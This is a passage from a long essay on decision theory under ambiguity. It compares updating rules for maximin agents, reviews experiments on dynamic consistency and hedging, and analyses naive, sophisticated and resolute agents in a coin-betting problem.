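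Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, defend enlarging the set. They imagine a government advised by a panel of experts, each with one probability distribution. If the experts all prefer one policy, the government adopts it. Otherwise, it picks the policy whose lowest expected utility across the panel is highest. To keep the government from making decisions it would later regret, they add imaginary experts to the panel until the set is rectangular. The new experts must agree with the old ones about how likely each observation is and what to believe after it, and every original expert keeps a veto.

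They say that the government could instead be consistent by listening to only one expert, but that no objective procedure would pick the best one. In the coin problem, the agent can be consistent only by imagining experts who believe in a link between the coins or by becoming a Bayesian, because a set with two different values of p and no prior that links the coins lacks the combinations that would make it rectangular.

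### Letting the plan select the priors

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the hedge and drop consequentialism. They require only that the chosen plan remain optimal after the observation among the available plans that would have done the same thing if the observation had been different.

Under their rule, after an observation, the agent finds the priors in its original set under which a Bayesian would carry out the plan. It keeps at least one of these, which we can call r. It may keep another prior only if, after the observation, the planned act is worth at least as much under that prior as under r. It then applies Bayes' theorem to every prior it has kept.

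This guarantees that the agent carries out its plan. The planned act now has its lowest expected utility under r, so the agent values it at that amount. The agent values each alternative at no more than that alternative's expected utility under r, which is no higher than the planned act's.

In the coin problem, the agent planned to accept bet 1 after heads. A Bayesian would accept it if p is at least 5/11, so the largest set of values of p the agent may keep runs from 5/11 to 0.6. The agent planned to accept bet 2 after tails, and the largest set it may keep then runs from 0.4 to 6/11. With these sets, the agent accepts the bet it planned to accept after each outcome, and looking at the coin does not make it worse off.

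If the agent keeps the largest permitted set, it is indifferent between taking and refusing bet 1, which is worth nothing at p = 5/11, although in advance it valued the whole plan at 5 cents. If it keeps a smaller set, such as the range from 0.5 to 0.6 after heads, it values bet 1 at 5 cents. However, Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule for updating a maximin agent can always prevent a strict preference from becoming indifference.

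The rule also protects the agent from the seller in the earlier example, who sold the agent a commitment and then a release from it. Once the coin has landed, the agent would pay nothing for the release.

The drawback is that an irrelevant coin changes the agent's beliefs. After heads it stops considering p = 0.42, and after tails it stops considering p = 0.58, though neither result is evidence about the mystery coin. Bade's theorem implies that the agent cannot keep both its hedge and its plan without some such change.

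The agent's beliefs after heads also depend on what tails would have led to. If tails would have led to bet 2, the agent drops every p below 5/11 and accepts bet 1. If tails would have led to no bet, the agent had planned to refuse bet 1, so it has to keep at least one value of p no higher than 5/11. Someone who met the agent just after the flip could not predict its answer without knowing whether tails would have led to bet 2. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about agents who care about sunk costs applies here too. Hanany and Klibanoff reply that if an agent is not a Bayesian, its later choices must depend on earlier ones for its behaviour to be consistent. The economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen share this view.

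Hanany and Klibanoff show that the agent cannot in general avoid this dependence by keeping a smaller set of priors that suits many problems at once, although in the coin problem it could keep only p = 1/2 after either result. Their example is a version of Ellsberg's urn in which the probability of black lies between 1/4 and 5/12 (they label the colours differently). If yellow pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on red, so after learning that the ball is not yellow it keeps the priors that give red a chance between 1/2 and 4/7. If yellow pays the prize, it plans to bet on black and keeps the priors that give red a chance between 4/9 and 1/2.

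A chance of one half lies in both ranges. But suppose that, if the ball is not yellow, the agent can also take a sure 19/36 of the prize. This does not change its best plans, but to carry them out it must think red's chance is at least 19/36 in the first problem and at most 17/36 in the second. No set of priors satisfies both, so a consistent agent's beliefs must depend on which options it has.

No special updating rule is needed if the original set of priors is rectangular for the observation. The largest set that Hanany and Klibanoff's rule allows then contains every updated prior, so their rule becomes ordinary prior-by-prior conditioning.

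### Updating the least favourable prior

In a simpler and more recent proposal, *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) has the agent find a least favourable prior when it makes its plan, update only that prior, and then choose as a Bayesian would. In terms of the previous section's games, nature picks a prior before the observation and cannot change it afterwards.

The neatest repair so far seems to be for the agent to use p = 1/2 in the coin problem. It would then accept either bet, valuing each at 5 cents, and its opinion of the mystery coin would be the same after heads as after tails.

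However, the agent began with a range because it had no basis for choosing one value of p, and it now acts as if it had a basis. Suppose that after the flip a stranger offers it bet 1 for 54 cents. An agent that still had the whole range would refuse, but this agent expects to gain a cent and accepts. The choice of prior also depends on which bets the agent might face. If bet 1 had been the only one, the agent would have used a lower value of p and planned to refuse.

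Both repairs require the agent to remember how it arrived at its beliefs. *The Price of Relearning* (2026) gives an example of what happens when it doesn't. An agent thinks the probability of a good state is between 0.3 and 0.7, and receives a favourable signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. Prior-by-prior conditioning changes the range to about 0.63 to 0.90. The agent can take a certain payoff of 0.3, or a risky option that pays 1 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad. The risky option's lowest expected payoff across the range is about 0.26, so the agent plans to take the safe option.

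But suppose that when the time comes, the agent forms a new range from scratch and settles on 0.7 to 0.9. The risky option is now worth 0.4, and the agent takes it. It has reversed its plan even though both ranges are reasonable readings of the same evidence.

An agent that did this in the coin problem would immediately undo Hanany and Klibanoff's repair. The flip gives it no evidence about p, so it would form the range 0.4 to 0.6 again and refuse.

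### Consistent about signals but not about coins

Bade accepts some inconsistency. She calls an agent semi-consistent if it sticks to its plans when it receives a signal about the world, but does not change its preferences when it learns the outcome of an independent randomising device. She wants an agent that behaves differently from a Bayesian but still usually benefits from information.

In the clinic example, the test result is a signal about the patient, so a semi-consistent doctor would keep saying "ill" whatever the result.

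In one of Bade's examples, an agent gains from information even though the information sometimes leaves it less certain. An event X has a known probability of one half. The agent can choose a bet that pays 21 if X happens, a bet that pays 21 if X does not happen, or a sure 10. Before choosing, it receives one of three signals. The first shows that X happened, and the second shows that it did not. The third comes 30 per cent of the time and leaves the chance of X anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3.

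After the third signal, a bet on or against X could be worth as little as 7, so the agent takes the sure 10. Before the signal arrives, this plan is worth 0.7 × 21 + 0.3 × 10 = 17.7, compared with 10.5 if the agent had to bet without a signal, so it wants the information. No Bayesian would take the 10, because for any probability of X at least one of the bets is worth 10.5 or more. The agent could also secure 10.5 by flipping a coin to choose between the bets, but it knows it would not follow the coin, so it doesn't try.

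Semi-consistency does not change the agent's behaviour in the coin problem. The selecting coin is an independent randomising device, so the agent still refuses either bet after the flip and would still pay up to 5 cents to answer in advance. Bade's approach separates this loss from losses caused by real signals, and treats it as a drawback that comes with an agent whose choices show a dislike of ambiguity.

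The agent's behaviour then depends on what counts as a randomising device. Greinecker and Kuzmics's trader, for example, faces an uninformative market price. If the price counts as a signal, a semi-consistent trader carries out its plan and makes an average profit of 0.1, but if the price counts as a coin flip, the trader does nothing when it falls in the gap. Bade's model classifies events as one or the other at the start, but it is hard to see why the label should change what the trader does when the price and the coin are equally uninformative.

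### What the agent expects to learn

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the conflict between consistency and ambiguity aversion comes from a poor formulation of consistency. An agent plans for the contingencies it envisages, but theorists usually choose the contingencies themselves, so they may call the agent inconsistent over a contingency it never planned for.

His example has the same structure as Ellsberg's urn. An investor is considering a company whose only drug is in trials. She knows that the drug has a 1/3 chance of regular performance, but not how the remaining 2/3 divides between good and bad. The standard argument is about what she would do if she learned that the performance is not bad. It establishes an inconsistency only if she expects to learn whether the performance is bad and nothing else. But she might think that the company could also report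 nothing.

Under Hill's version of dynamic consistency, an agent that expects to like one option at least as much as another in every contingency it envisages must like the first option at least as much now. If the investor expects to prefer one investment on hearing "not bad" and the other on hearing nothing, either preference is consistent today. Hill shows that an agent can meet this condition, ignore branches that did not occur, and still be averse to ambiguity.

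This is a fair answer to an argument that doesn't specify what the agent expects to learn, but it does not settle the coin problem, where the agent knows it will see heads or tails. Hill proves that if an agent satisfies his condition and expects to learn exactly which of several exclusive events has happened, its set of priors must be rectangular for those events. He takes this to justify rectangular sets, and says that a theorist who finds an agent with a different set should check whether the agent has the same decision in mind.

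Hill uses the result to deny that maximin agents are averse to free information. An agent's choice about whether to learn something affects what it expects to believe later and so, if it is consistent, what it believes now. Hill compares this to insurance, where the chance of damage to a property may depend on whether the owner is insured. The agent should therefore evaluate looking using the set of probabilities it would have after agreeing to look, and not looking using the set it would have after declining. He proves that information never has negative value, whatever the agent's options, if and only if the first set is contained in the second.

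The investor's case shows how this can fail. Suppose she expects to learn whether the drug's performance is regular, and someone offers to tell her whether it is bad. If she would learn both, her set shrinks and she always accepts. If the new information would replace the old, her probability for regular performance might widen from exactly 1/3 to a range from 2/15 to 4/5, and she might decline. Hill concludes that an agent refuses information only when accepting it would mean losing other information the agent had expected to receive.

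In the coin problem, an agent that agrees to look needs a rectangular set, and the only rectangular sets inside its original one contain a single value of p. With such a set, it has no reason to avoid looking, since the best plan is worth at least 5 cents at every p. But it then becomes a Bayesian just by agreeing to look at an unrelated coin. Hill points out that a single prior always satisfies his condition, but does not explain why an agent with no basis for choosing a value of p should settle on one at that moment.

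The agent could instead enlarge its set when it agrees to look. It would then expect to refuse both bets, and would pay 5 cents to avoid looking. This does not contradict Hill's theorem, in which one source of information is at least as informative as another only if every agent, whatever its utilities and options, would find it at least as valuable. But Hill's description of what the agent loses by looking no longer fits. The agent would learn nothing else by declining to look at the selecting coin, so looking cannot deprive it of other information. By looking, it loses its knowledge that p is the same after heads as after tails, and seeing a fair coin land is no reason to give that up.

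### The repairs on the coin problem

The table assumes that an agent that answers before the flip cannot withdraw. Hill's approach has two rows because it does not determine which rectangular set the agent adopts.

| Repair | Answer before the flip | Answer after the flip | Most it would pay not to look | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prior-by-prior conditioning) | Accept | Refuse | 5 cents | Dynamic consistency |
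| Maximum-likelihood updating, or Kovach's compromise | Accept | Refuse | 5 cents | Dynamic consistency |
| Rectangular set from the start | Refuse | Refuse | Nothing | The hedge, and the knowledge that the coins are independent |
| Hanany and Klibanoff's rule | Accept | Accept | Nothing | Consequentialism |
| Updating a least favourable prior, p = 1/2 | Accept | Accept | Nothing | Consequentialism, and the range for p after the flip |
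| Bade's semi-consistency | Accept | Refuse | 5 cents | Dynamic consistency about coin flips |
| Hill, with a single prior on agreeing to look | Accept | Accept at least one of the bets | Nothing | The range for p once it agrees to look |
| Hill, with an enlarged set on agreeing to look | Accept | Refuse | 5 cents | The knowledge that the coins are independent, once it agrees to look |

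## What do people do in experiments of this kind?

An agent that dislikes ambiguity usually has to give up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism. Theorists disagree about which it should give up, and economists have run experiments to see which one people do give up. They have also tested whether people value a coin flip as a hedge and avoid information that turns known odds into unknown ones. A maximin agent that updates prior by prior would give up dynamic consistency, value the coin flip and avoid the information. People behave like this agent in some of these respects but not in others.

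### Changing bets after learning about the ball

Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, filled a bucket with 10 yellow balls and 20 others that were blue or green in an unknown proportion. Subjects chose between winning €4 on yellow and winning it on blue. They also chose between winning it on yellow or green and winning it on blue or green. They then made both choices again for the case where they learned that the drawn ball was not green.

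Once green is ruled out, a bet on yellow or green is the same as a bet on yellow. A consequentialist therefore answers the last two questions the same way, while a dynamically consistent subject repeats the original answers. Ambiguity-averse subjects cannot do both, because their original answers follow Ellsberg's pattern and so differ from each other.

Ninety people took part, nearly all of them students. Dominiak and colleagues dropped six who reported no confidence in at least one choice, since they were probably indifferent. The other 84 divided as follows.

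| Behaviour after learning "not green" | Ambiguity-averse | Ambiguity-neutral | Ambiguity-loving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied both requirements | – | 21 | – |
| Broke only dynamic consistency | 35 | 3 | 6 |
| Broke only consequentialism | 6 | – | 0 |
| Broke both | 5 | 8 | 0 |

Of the 46 ambiguity-averse subjects, 35 satisfied consequentialism and violated dynamic consistency. Of these, 29 bet on yellow after learning that the ball was not green, as prior-by-prior updating predicts. The other six bet on blue, as maximum-likelihood updating predicts. About a third of all the subjects therefore made choices consistent with maximin and prior-by-prior updating.

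This is weaker evidence of broken plans than it looks. Subjects only imagined learning that the ball was not green. Each question also had its own draw, and if the ball drawn for either of the last two questions was green, the experimenters redrew until they got another color. A green ball could therefore never win the prize in those questions. Even someone who had planned every answer in advance had a reason to bet on yellow, so some of the 35 may not have abandoned any plan.

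In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020), Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues gave 157 subjects in Rotterdam real information about a card they had already bet on. The card came from a bag of 200 numbered cards. Of the 100 odd cards, 33 were red and the rest were blue or yellow in an unknown proportion, and the even cards had exactly the same composition. Subjects chose one colour to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even, and could win €10.

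Betting on red in both cases wins on 66 cards. Betting on blue for odd and yellow for even wins on 67, however many blue cards there are, because one fewer blue card in each half means one more yellow card in each half. The card's number works like the coin in Raiffa's problem. After the draw, subjects learned whether the card was odd or even and chose a colour again. They could no longer hedge, and while red had a 33 per cent chance of winning, blue's chance could be anything from 1 to 67 per cent.

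A maximin agent that treats every composition as possible would plan to bet on blue and yellow, then switch to red. Bleichrodt and colleagues used a separate bag to class 51 of their subjects as ambiguity-averse. Of the 22 who made a hedging plan, 17 switched to red, as the maximin agent would, and four kept to the plan. This experiment resembles the coin problem more closely than the others do.

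However, many ambiguity-averse subjects did not hedge. Eighteen of them satisfied both requirements by choosing red throughout, although the hedge would have won on one more card. A comprehension question had explained how to hedge. But hedging added only 5 cents to the average winnings, and Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect that some people did not think this worth the effort.

In both experiments, about three-quarters of all subjects were consequentialist (77 and 73 per cent), and ambiguity-averse subjects were more likely to violate dynamic consistency than consequentialism. In Rotterdam, 47 per cent of ambiguity-averse subjects violated dynamic consistency and 26 per cent violated consequentialism. If those who chose red for both odd and even cards don't count as dynamically consistent, only 18 per cent of the ambiguity-averse subjects were consistent, compared with 13 per cent in the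 earlier experiment.

These results support theories that drop dynamic consistency, and maximin expected utility with prior-by-prior conditioning is only one of them. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that other tests have found little support for maximin expected utility itself. Their subjects didn't know they would choose again, so the experiment can't show whether people foresee their own switch. In the coin problem, the agent pays not to look only because it foresees that it will refuse.

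### Hedging with a coin

Dominiak and Schnedler (2009), in *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization*, measured what people would pay for Raiffa's coin flip. One urn held ten white and ten yellow balls, and another held twenty white and yellow balls in an unknown proportion. Subjects priced tickets that won if the ball drawn from a given urn was a given colour. They also priced a ticket on the unknown urn for which a coin toss determined the winning colour.

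A maximin agent values the coin-toss ticket as an even chance of the prize. If it is equally unsure about both colours, it values a ticket on either colour alone at less. Of 88 subjects, 48 were ambiguity-averse, meaning they valued the urn with known contents more highly. Only ten of the 48 behaved as the rule predicts, valuing the coin-toss ticket above both single-colour tickets. Another 24 valued it between the two or equal to at least one of them, and 14 valued it below both.

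Dominiak and Schnedler say that none of the leading theories of ambiguity aversion explains the behaviour of the 14 subjects who disliked the toss. Twelve of them valued white and yellow tickets on the unknown urn equally, yet preferred to know which colour they had. They may have disliked complicated bets or leaving the colour to a coin. The stakes were small, as a winning ticket paid 10 cents, though each subject could receive up to 160 tickets.

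Experimenters often ask several questions and then pay for one chosen at random. Dominiak and Schnedler paid for every choice because that method adds another random draw. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, tested whether the draw hides ambiguity aversion. Their known bag held one red and one blue chip, and their unknown bag held two chips that could each be either colour. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown one.

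Suppose a subject chooses a bag for a bet on red and a bag for a bet on blue, and each bet is equally likely to be the one that counts. Choosing the unknown bag both times gives an even chance of €10.20, because whatever the colour of the chip, the bet on that colour is as likely to count as the other. Choosing the known bag both times gives an even chance of €10. A maximin agent that treats the two questions as a single problem should therefore choose the unknown bag twice. If it had only one bet, it would choose the known bag if its range for the chance of winning from the unknown bag went below about 0.49.

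Of the 84 subjects who made a single bet, half chose the known bag. Among 350 others, who were paid for one randomly selected question, only 25 to 29 per cent chose the known bag for both colours. It made no significant difference whether the experimenters selected the question after drawing the chips or sealed it in an envelope before the subjects chose. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of ambiguity-averse people treat each question separately, while the other half answer as if they combined the questions and used the random payment as a hedge.

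Random choice would have produced similar figures for the known bag, but it doesn't fit the pairs of answers. Subjects choosing at random would pick the known bag half the time when asked once and a quarter of the time in both of two questions. They would also give all four possible pairs of answers equally often. In the two versions with two questions, however, 35 and 37 of the 87 subjects chose the unknown bag for both colours, while only 6 and 9 chose it for red alone.

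A person with only one bet could also hedge by picking a colour at random in their head. In some models, this hedge works only if someone has already filled the unknown bag. In a follow-up with 215 subjects, Baillon and colleagues filled the bag either before or after people chose. The timing made no detectable difference to those making a single bet, so they didn't seem to be picking at random in their heads. But the pandemic ended the follow-up early, so it might have missed a small effect.

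This is hard to reconcile with the results for the coin-toss tickets. Few people were willing to pay more for a ticket that included a toss, but about half of ambiguity-averse people seemed to benefit from a toss when it was part of how the experimenter paid them. Perhaps people see a toss as a complication when they have to put a price on it, but don't notice it when it is in the instructions. Maximin expected utility can't describe everyone in either case, and it describes the people who seemed to benefit only if they treat the whole experiment as one decision.

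Random payment also affects how much we can trust the other experiments. Bleichrodt and colleagues paid each subject for one randomly assigned decision, so they may have undercounted the ambiguity-averse subjects. This is a practical consequence of Bade's point that nobody can detect ambiguity aversion in the choices of an agent that settles on one plan for all its decisions and keeps to it.

### Messages that may be lies

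The agent in the coin problem refuses after the flip because seeing the coin dilates its chance of winning. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, looked for this effect in 91 Princeton undergraduates and analysed the answers of 89. A computer drew a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours, then displayed a message about the ball's colour. A chip drawn from a bag of 100 determined whether the message was true. The chips also came in two colours, but in an unknown proportion.

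Before the message, a bet on either colour has an even chance of winning. After the message, the chance that the ball is the colour named equals the chance that the message is true, which nobody knows. A maximin agent that updates prior by prior should therefore value the bet less after either message, and should want to avoid the message. Maximum-likelihood updating leads to the same prediction, because both messages are equally likely under every prior.

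Subjects valued a $20 bet with and without a message. They also chose repeatedly between no message and a message with a larger or smaller prize.

| | Ambiguity-averse (35) | Ambiguity-neutral (37) | Ambiguity-seeking (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the bet's value after the message | 11% | 30% | 59% |
| Left it unchanged | 57% | 68% | 29% |
| Lowered it | 31% | 3% | 12% |
| Wanted a larger prize to accept the message | 37% | 43% | 18% |

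Most ambiguity-averse subjects did not change their valuation. Yet they clearly disliked unknown odds in the urn itself, since half of them valued a bet on an ambiguous urn at least $2.50 below a bet on the known one. Some of them avoided the message, but ambiguity-neutral subjects, who have no reason to avoid it because of dilation, did so at least as often.

Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that their subjects may have followed an updating rule like Hanany and Klibanoff's, under which the agent carries out its plan and so values the bet as before. Or people may ignore a message that can only make their odds less clear. They don't ignore every message, since most ambiguity-seeking subjects raised their valuations, and so did a third of ambiguity-averse subjects when the urn was also ambiguous.

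Some people may not have worked out what the message implied. The urn still held 50 balls of each colour, and people had to reason about the bag of chips to see that the odds were now unclear. In the Rotterdam experiment, by contrast, subjects could see that 33 of the 100 remaining cards were red and that no one knew how many were blue. This difference might explain why most of the Rotterdam subjects who had hedged reacted to the information, while most ambiguity-averse people in Princeton did not.

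This result counts against combining maximin expected utility with either of the two usual updating rules, but not against the rule for valuing bets before any information arrives. It also depends on the assumption that people feel the same about an unknown bag that controls a message as about an unknown urn that determines their prize. An error in a subject's first valuation could have made that person look ambiguity-averse and made the value seem to fall after the message. Such errors would exaggerate the predicted effect, so they can't explain why it was mostly absent.

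Others have studied messages of uncertain reliability without testing for dilation. Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022), in *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, found that ambiguous language had a significant effect on one group of subjects. Epstein and Halevy (2023), in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, examined people's attitudes to information open to several interpretations. Shishkin and Ortoleva report that, in an earlier version of that work, people departed further from Bayes' theorem when they did not know a signal's accuracy.

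### Paying to keep a hedge

In *A Test of Information Aversion*, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020) used a message that was certain to be true but removed a hedge. They had two urns with the same description, each holding 21 numbered balls. In each urn, five balls were green and marked 1, and five were blue and marked 2. The other eleven were either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4, in an unknown proportion.

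Subjects first bet on one urn without knowing the ball's colour. They chose to bet either on 1 or 2 or on 3 or 4, and a win paid €10 and a loss €4. They then faced the same choice for the other urn after learning the colour of the ball drawn from it, with 50 cents added to every payment. Finally, they chose which of their two bets to keep.

Without knowing the colour, a bet on 3 or 4 wins with a known chance of 11/21 and is worth about €7.14 on average. If the subject learns that the ball is green, this bet wins only on a 3, and the chance of that could be anything from 0 to 11/16. The chance of a 1 is then between 5/16 and 1. A maximin agent that considers every composition possible would bet on 1, which it values at about €6.38 even with the extra 50 cents. The calculation is the same if the ball is blue, so the agent would keep the uninformed bet.

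No Bayesian who cares only about average winnings would do this. Once the colour is known, at least one of the two bets has at least a one-half chance of winning, so the better bet is worth at least €7.50.

In the experiment, 62 per cent of subjects kept the uninformed bet and gave up the 50 cents. Kops and Pasichnichenko found that this choice was correlated with ambiguity aversion. In *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion*, the version they later published, they conclude that information can have negative value when it makes hedging against ambiguity impossible. This result is much closer to the coin problem than the Princeton result is, and it supports the rule's prediction that people will sacrifice money to keep a hedge.

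But these subjects already knew the colour when they chose which bet to keep, so they weren't choosing whether to learn it. To infer that people would avoid the information, Kops and Pasichnichenko assume that the same person would have made the same choice after seeing the other colour. They also assume that subjects believed the two urns had the same contents, which they checked with a questionnaire. A subject who suspected that the urns differed might have preferred the first one for other reasons.

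### Is common behaviour rational?

An economist who uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms to predict behaviour should care that so few people valued a coin-toss ticket as a hedge. Someone who recommends maximin expected utility can reply that the people who didn't value the hedge made a mistake, but a critic can equally say that the 17 people in Rotterdam who hedged and then switched to red were mistaken.

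What most subjects did does not support the Bayesians either. Only 21 of the 84 subjects in the imagined-information experiment were ambiguity-neutral, consistent and consequentialist, and the share in Rotterdam was also about a quarter. Few Bayesians would regard this as an objection to their theory, because they think it describes how people should choose.

Experiments might bear more on rationality under the test that Al-Najjar and Weinstein borrow, in which a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after hearing it explained. Bleichrodt and colleagues could have shown the 17 subjects their two sets of choices and asked whether they wanted to change one. It would have supported Al-Najjar and Weinstein if subjects wanted to restore the hedge, and Siniscalchi if they stood by the switch.

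Even then, the answer could depend on which explanation people were given. People who watched one of Kuzmics and colleagues' two videos about Raiffa's problem might choose differently from people who watched the other, with no regrets in either group.

This test also assumes that rationality depends on what a person can live with. Someone who thinks it irrational to choose a dominated plan would reject that assumption, because refusing both bets in the coin problem is a dominated plan however many people would refuse without embarrassment.

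## Would an agent with this rule change it?

The people in Rotterdam who hedged and then switched to red did not know they would choose again, so they could not prepare for their change of mind. An agent that knows it is about to see the selecting coin can prepare, and what it does depends on how it treats its later choices.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

A naive agent picks the plan that looks best now and assumes it will follow that plan. Bradley and Stefánsson call such an agent myopic in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. In the coin problem, it plans to accept whichever bet comes up, and it doesn't mind looking at the coin because it expects to keep to its plan. Once it has looked, it values the bet at −6 cents and refuses it.

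A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose later and plans around that. The economist Robert Strotz wrote in 1955 that people who know they will change their minds can either bind themselves or pick the best plan they will carry out. In the coin problem, a sophisticated agent foresees both refusals and expects to get nothing if it sees the coin. It will therefore pay up to 5 cents to answer without looking, or to make its acceptance binding.

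A resolute agent carries out the plan it judged best in advance, even if it would choose differently if it started afresh. McClennen defended this way of choosing in 1990. A resolute agent looks at the coin and accepts the bet. It would pay nothing to avoid looking, because looking doesn't change what it does.

According to Bradley and Stefánsson, most decision theorists think that rationality requires sophistication. But if the agent has to see the coin and cannot bind itself, a sophisticated agent refuses both bets and earns nothing, just as a naive agent does, while a resolute agent makes 5 cents on average whatever p is. Sophistication helps only when the agent can buy a commitment or has to beware of someone who sells commitments.

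### Paying to enter and paying to leave

The naive agent can lose money to such a seller. Like the agent in the earlier example, it will pay up to 5 cents for a binding gamble on the coin problem, then up to 6 cents for a release once it has seen the coin. At prices of 4 and 5 cents, it would think it gained a cent on each trade, but it would end up with no bet and 9 cents poorer, however either coin landed.

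The seller needs no opinion about the mystery coin and takes little risk. If the agent unexpectedly kept the bet, it would cost the seller 5 cents on average at every p, but the seller would have received nearly that much for it.

The loss grows with the agent's ignorance. An agent whose range for p extends w either side of one half values a single bet at 5 − 110w cents. If w is more than 1/22, it will pay up to 110w − 5 cents to escape the bet, so with the 5 cents for entry it can lose up to 110w cents in total. That is 11 cents for the usual range, and 55 cents for an agent that thinks p could be anything from 0 to 1.

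| Agent | Most it pays to enter | Most it pays to leave | What it ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 5 cents | 6 cents | No bet, and a loss of up to 11 cents |
| Sophisticated, expecting the offer to cancel | Nothing | Doesn't enter | No bet and no loss |
| Resolute | 5 cents | Nothing | A gamble worth 5 cents, less the price of entry |

The sophisticated agent stays out because it knows it would later pay to cancel. The resolute agent enters and then refuses to cancel, even if cancelling costs only one cent.

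Sophistication protects an agent only from sales it foresees. If it believes the gamble is irrevocable and the seller later offers to cancel it, the agent pays for the gamble and then pays again to get out, like the naive agent. If it knows there is a chance s of such an offer at nearly 6 cents, the gamble is worth about 5 − 11s cents to it, so it should accept the gamble for free only if s is below 5/11. The seller can also exploit it before the coin lands. Suppose the agent has bought the gamble for 5 cents, and the seller then announces that it will offer to cancel the gamble after the flip. The agent foresees that it will pay almost 6 cents to get out, whereas without the offer it would keep a gamble worth 5 cents. It would therefore pay almost 11 cents for the seller to stay away, while the resolute agent would ignore the announcement.

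### Why keep to a plan?

Critics of alternatives to expected utility have long used sequences like this one. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) describes the charge that people with such preferences are vulnerable to "making book against themselves". Machina answers that the charge assumes consequentialism, a version over time of the separability these people reject. Separability means that an agent can compare two options in one event without considering what happens in others. An agent that values hedges cannot do this before the flip, so Machina asks why it should have to afterwards.

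Machina (1989) set out this defence at length in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* summarises his view as follows: an agent derives its later preferences from its earlier ones, taking into account the risks it has already borne, so its later choices always match its earlier ones. In the coin problem, an agent that has seen heads still counts the even chance it had of getting bet 2. It therefore compares accepting both bets, worth 5 cents, with accepting only bet 2, worth −3 cents, and takes bet 1.

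This has a strange consequence if an offer comes as a surprise. Suppose that after heads someone unexpectedly offers the agent 15 cents to give up bet 1. If the agent still counts the tails branch, taking the money amounts to an even chance of 15 cents or bet 2, which is worth only 4.5 cents at p = 0.6. Keeping bet 1, counted the same way, is worth 5 cents, so the agent turns the money down to keep a hedge against bet 2, which it can no longer get. But bet 1 alone is worth more than 15 cents only if p is above about 0.59, and the agent has no reason to think it is.

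Bradley and Stefánsson think an agent sometimes has a better reason to keep to its plan. They describe an official who can give some good to one person or, at a small cost, toss a coin to decide which of two others will receive it. The official prefers the toss because it spreads the chances more evenly. But once the coin has landed, giving the good to the first person avoids the cost and seems just as fair. A sophisticated official would foresee this and never toss the coin.

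That can't be right, they argue, since people often use coin tosses to treat each other fairly. Both people benefited from having a chance, and the official would take that benefit away by ignoring the result. Tossing again would not restore it, because the loser of the first toss would then have had a three-quarters chance overall and the winner only a quarter. An official who understands this will want to carry out the plan when the time comes, and can foresee doing so. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls this combination of foresight and resoluteness "wise choice".

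Bradley and Stefánsson find no such benefit in Ellsberg's three-colour problem, where an agent that bet on a known chance gains nothing lasting from it once new information has made the chance unknown. The coin problem seems similar. A loser can say "at least I had a fair chance" to someone who was dividing up a good, but the maximin agent wanted known odds because they made its gamble worth taking. After heads, the odds are unknown again, so the agent needs a different reason to accept bet 1, such as the 5 cents that an agent with this policy earns on average at every p.

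### What would the agent turn itself into?

The participant in the online debate who proposed the coin problem claimed that a maximin agent would, if it could, modify itself to avoid showing ambiguity aversion in this case. A program might do this by rewriting its own code.

The claim is right about a sophisticated agent that expects to see the coin. Without the change, this agent will refuse and get nothing. It expects 5 cents if it changes itself to accept, so it should pay up to 5 cents for the change. The resolute agent has no need to change. The naive agent would pay nothing because it expects to accept anyway, even though a seller can exploit it most easily.

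Several changes would earn the agent the 5 cents. It could replace its range for p with p = 1/2 and become a Bayesian. Or it could keep the range, use it once to choose a plan, and commit itself to following that plan. The difference doesn't matter if the coin problem is the only choice it will ever face.

Suppose instead that it will face the coin problem with a known probability s, and will otherwise get an offer of bet 1 alone. It will know which has happened. A Bayesian with p = 1/2 accepts every bet, and the maximin agent, looking ahead, values that policy at its worst case of p = 0.4, which is

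5s − 6(1 − s) = 11s − 6 cents.

The best plan is to accept whichever bet comes up in the coin problem and refuse bet 1 when it comes alone. This plan is worth 5s cents, where s is the probability of facing the coin problem. If the two situations are equally likely, becoming a Bayesian is worth −0.5 cents, staying the same is worth 0, and becoming resolute is worth 2.5. The agent prefers becoming a Bayesian to staying the same only if s is above 6/11, and never prefers becoming a Bayesian to becoming resolute.

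So the participant's claim doesn't apply to every bet the agent might face. By its own standards, the agent should stop changing its mind about its plans, but it has no reason to settle on an opinion about the mystery coin.

By the minimax argument given earlier, some prior still makes this plan optimal. A Bayesian who accepts bet 1 in the coin problem but refuses it when it is offered alone must be exactly indifferent to it, which means p = 5/11. As before, the prior changes with the bets the agent expects, so an observer who took it for a belief would conclude that the agent's opinion of the coin depended on which bets people were going to offer. In *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares discussed Bayesians who imitate the maximin agent by adopting strange priors. The prior is just as strange in this case, where the maximin agent imitates a Bayesian.

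The agent also has no reason to change if its bets don't hedge each other. Suppose heads leads to bet 1 on one mystery coin, and tails leads to bet 2 on a different mystery coin with its own unknown bias. The first coin could have a 0.4 chance of heads and the second a 0.6 chance, in which case both bets are bad. Before the flip, accepting whichever bet comes up is worth −6 cents to the agent, so it refuses both before and after the flip, and becoming resolute wouldn't change what it does.

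### The change has to come before the agent looks

Once the agent has seen heads, it values accepting bet 1 at −6 cents and no longer wants to be an agent that accepts. The change is worth 5 cents as long as the agent doesn't know the result, even if the coin has already landed.

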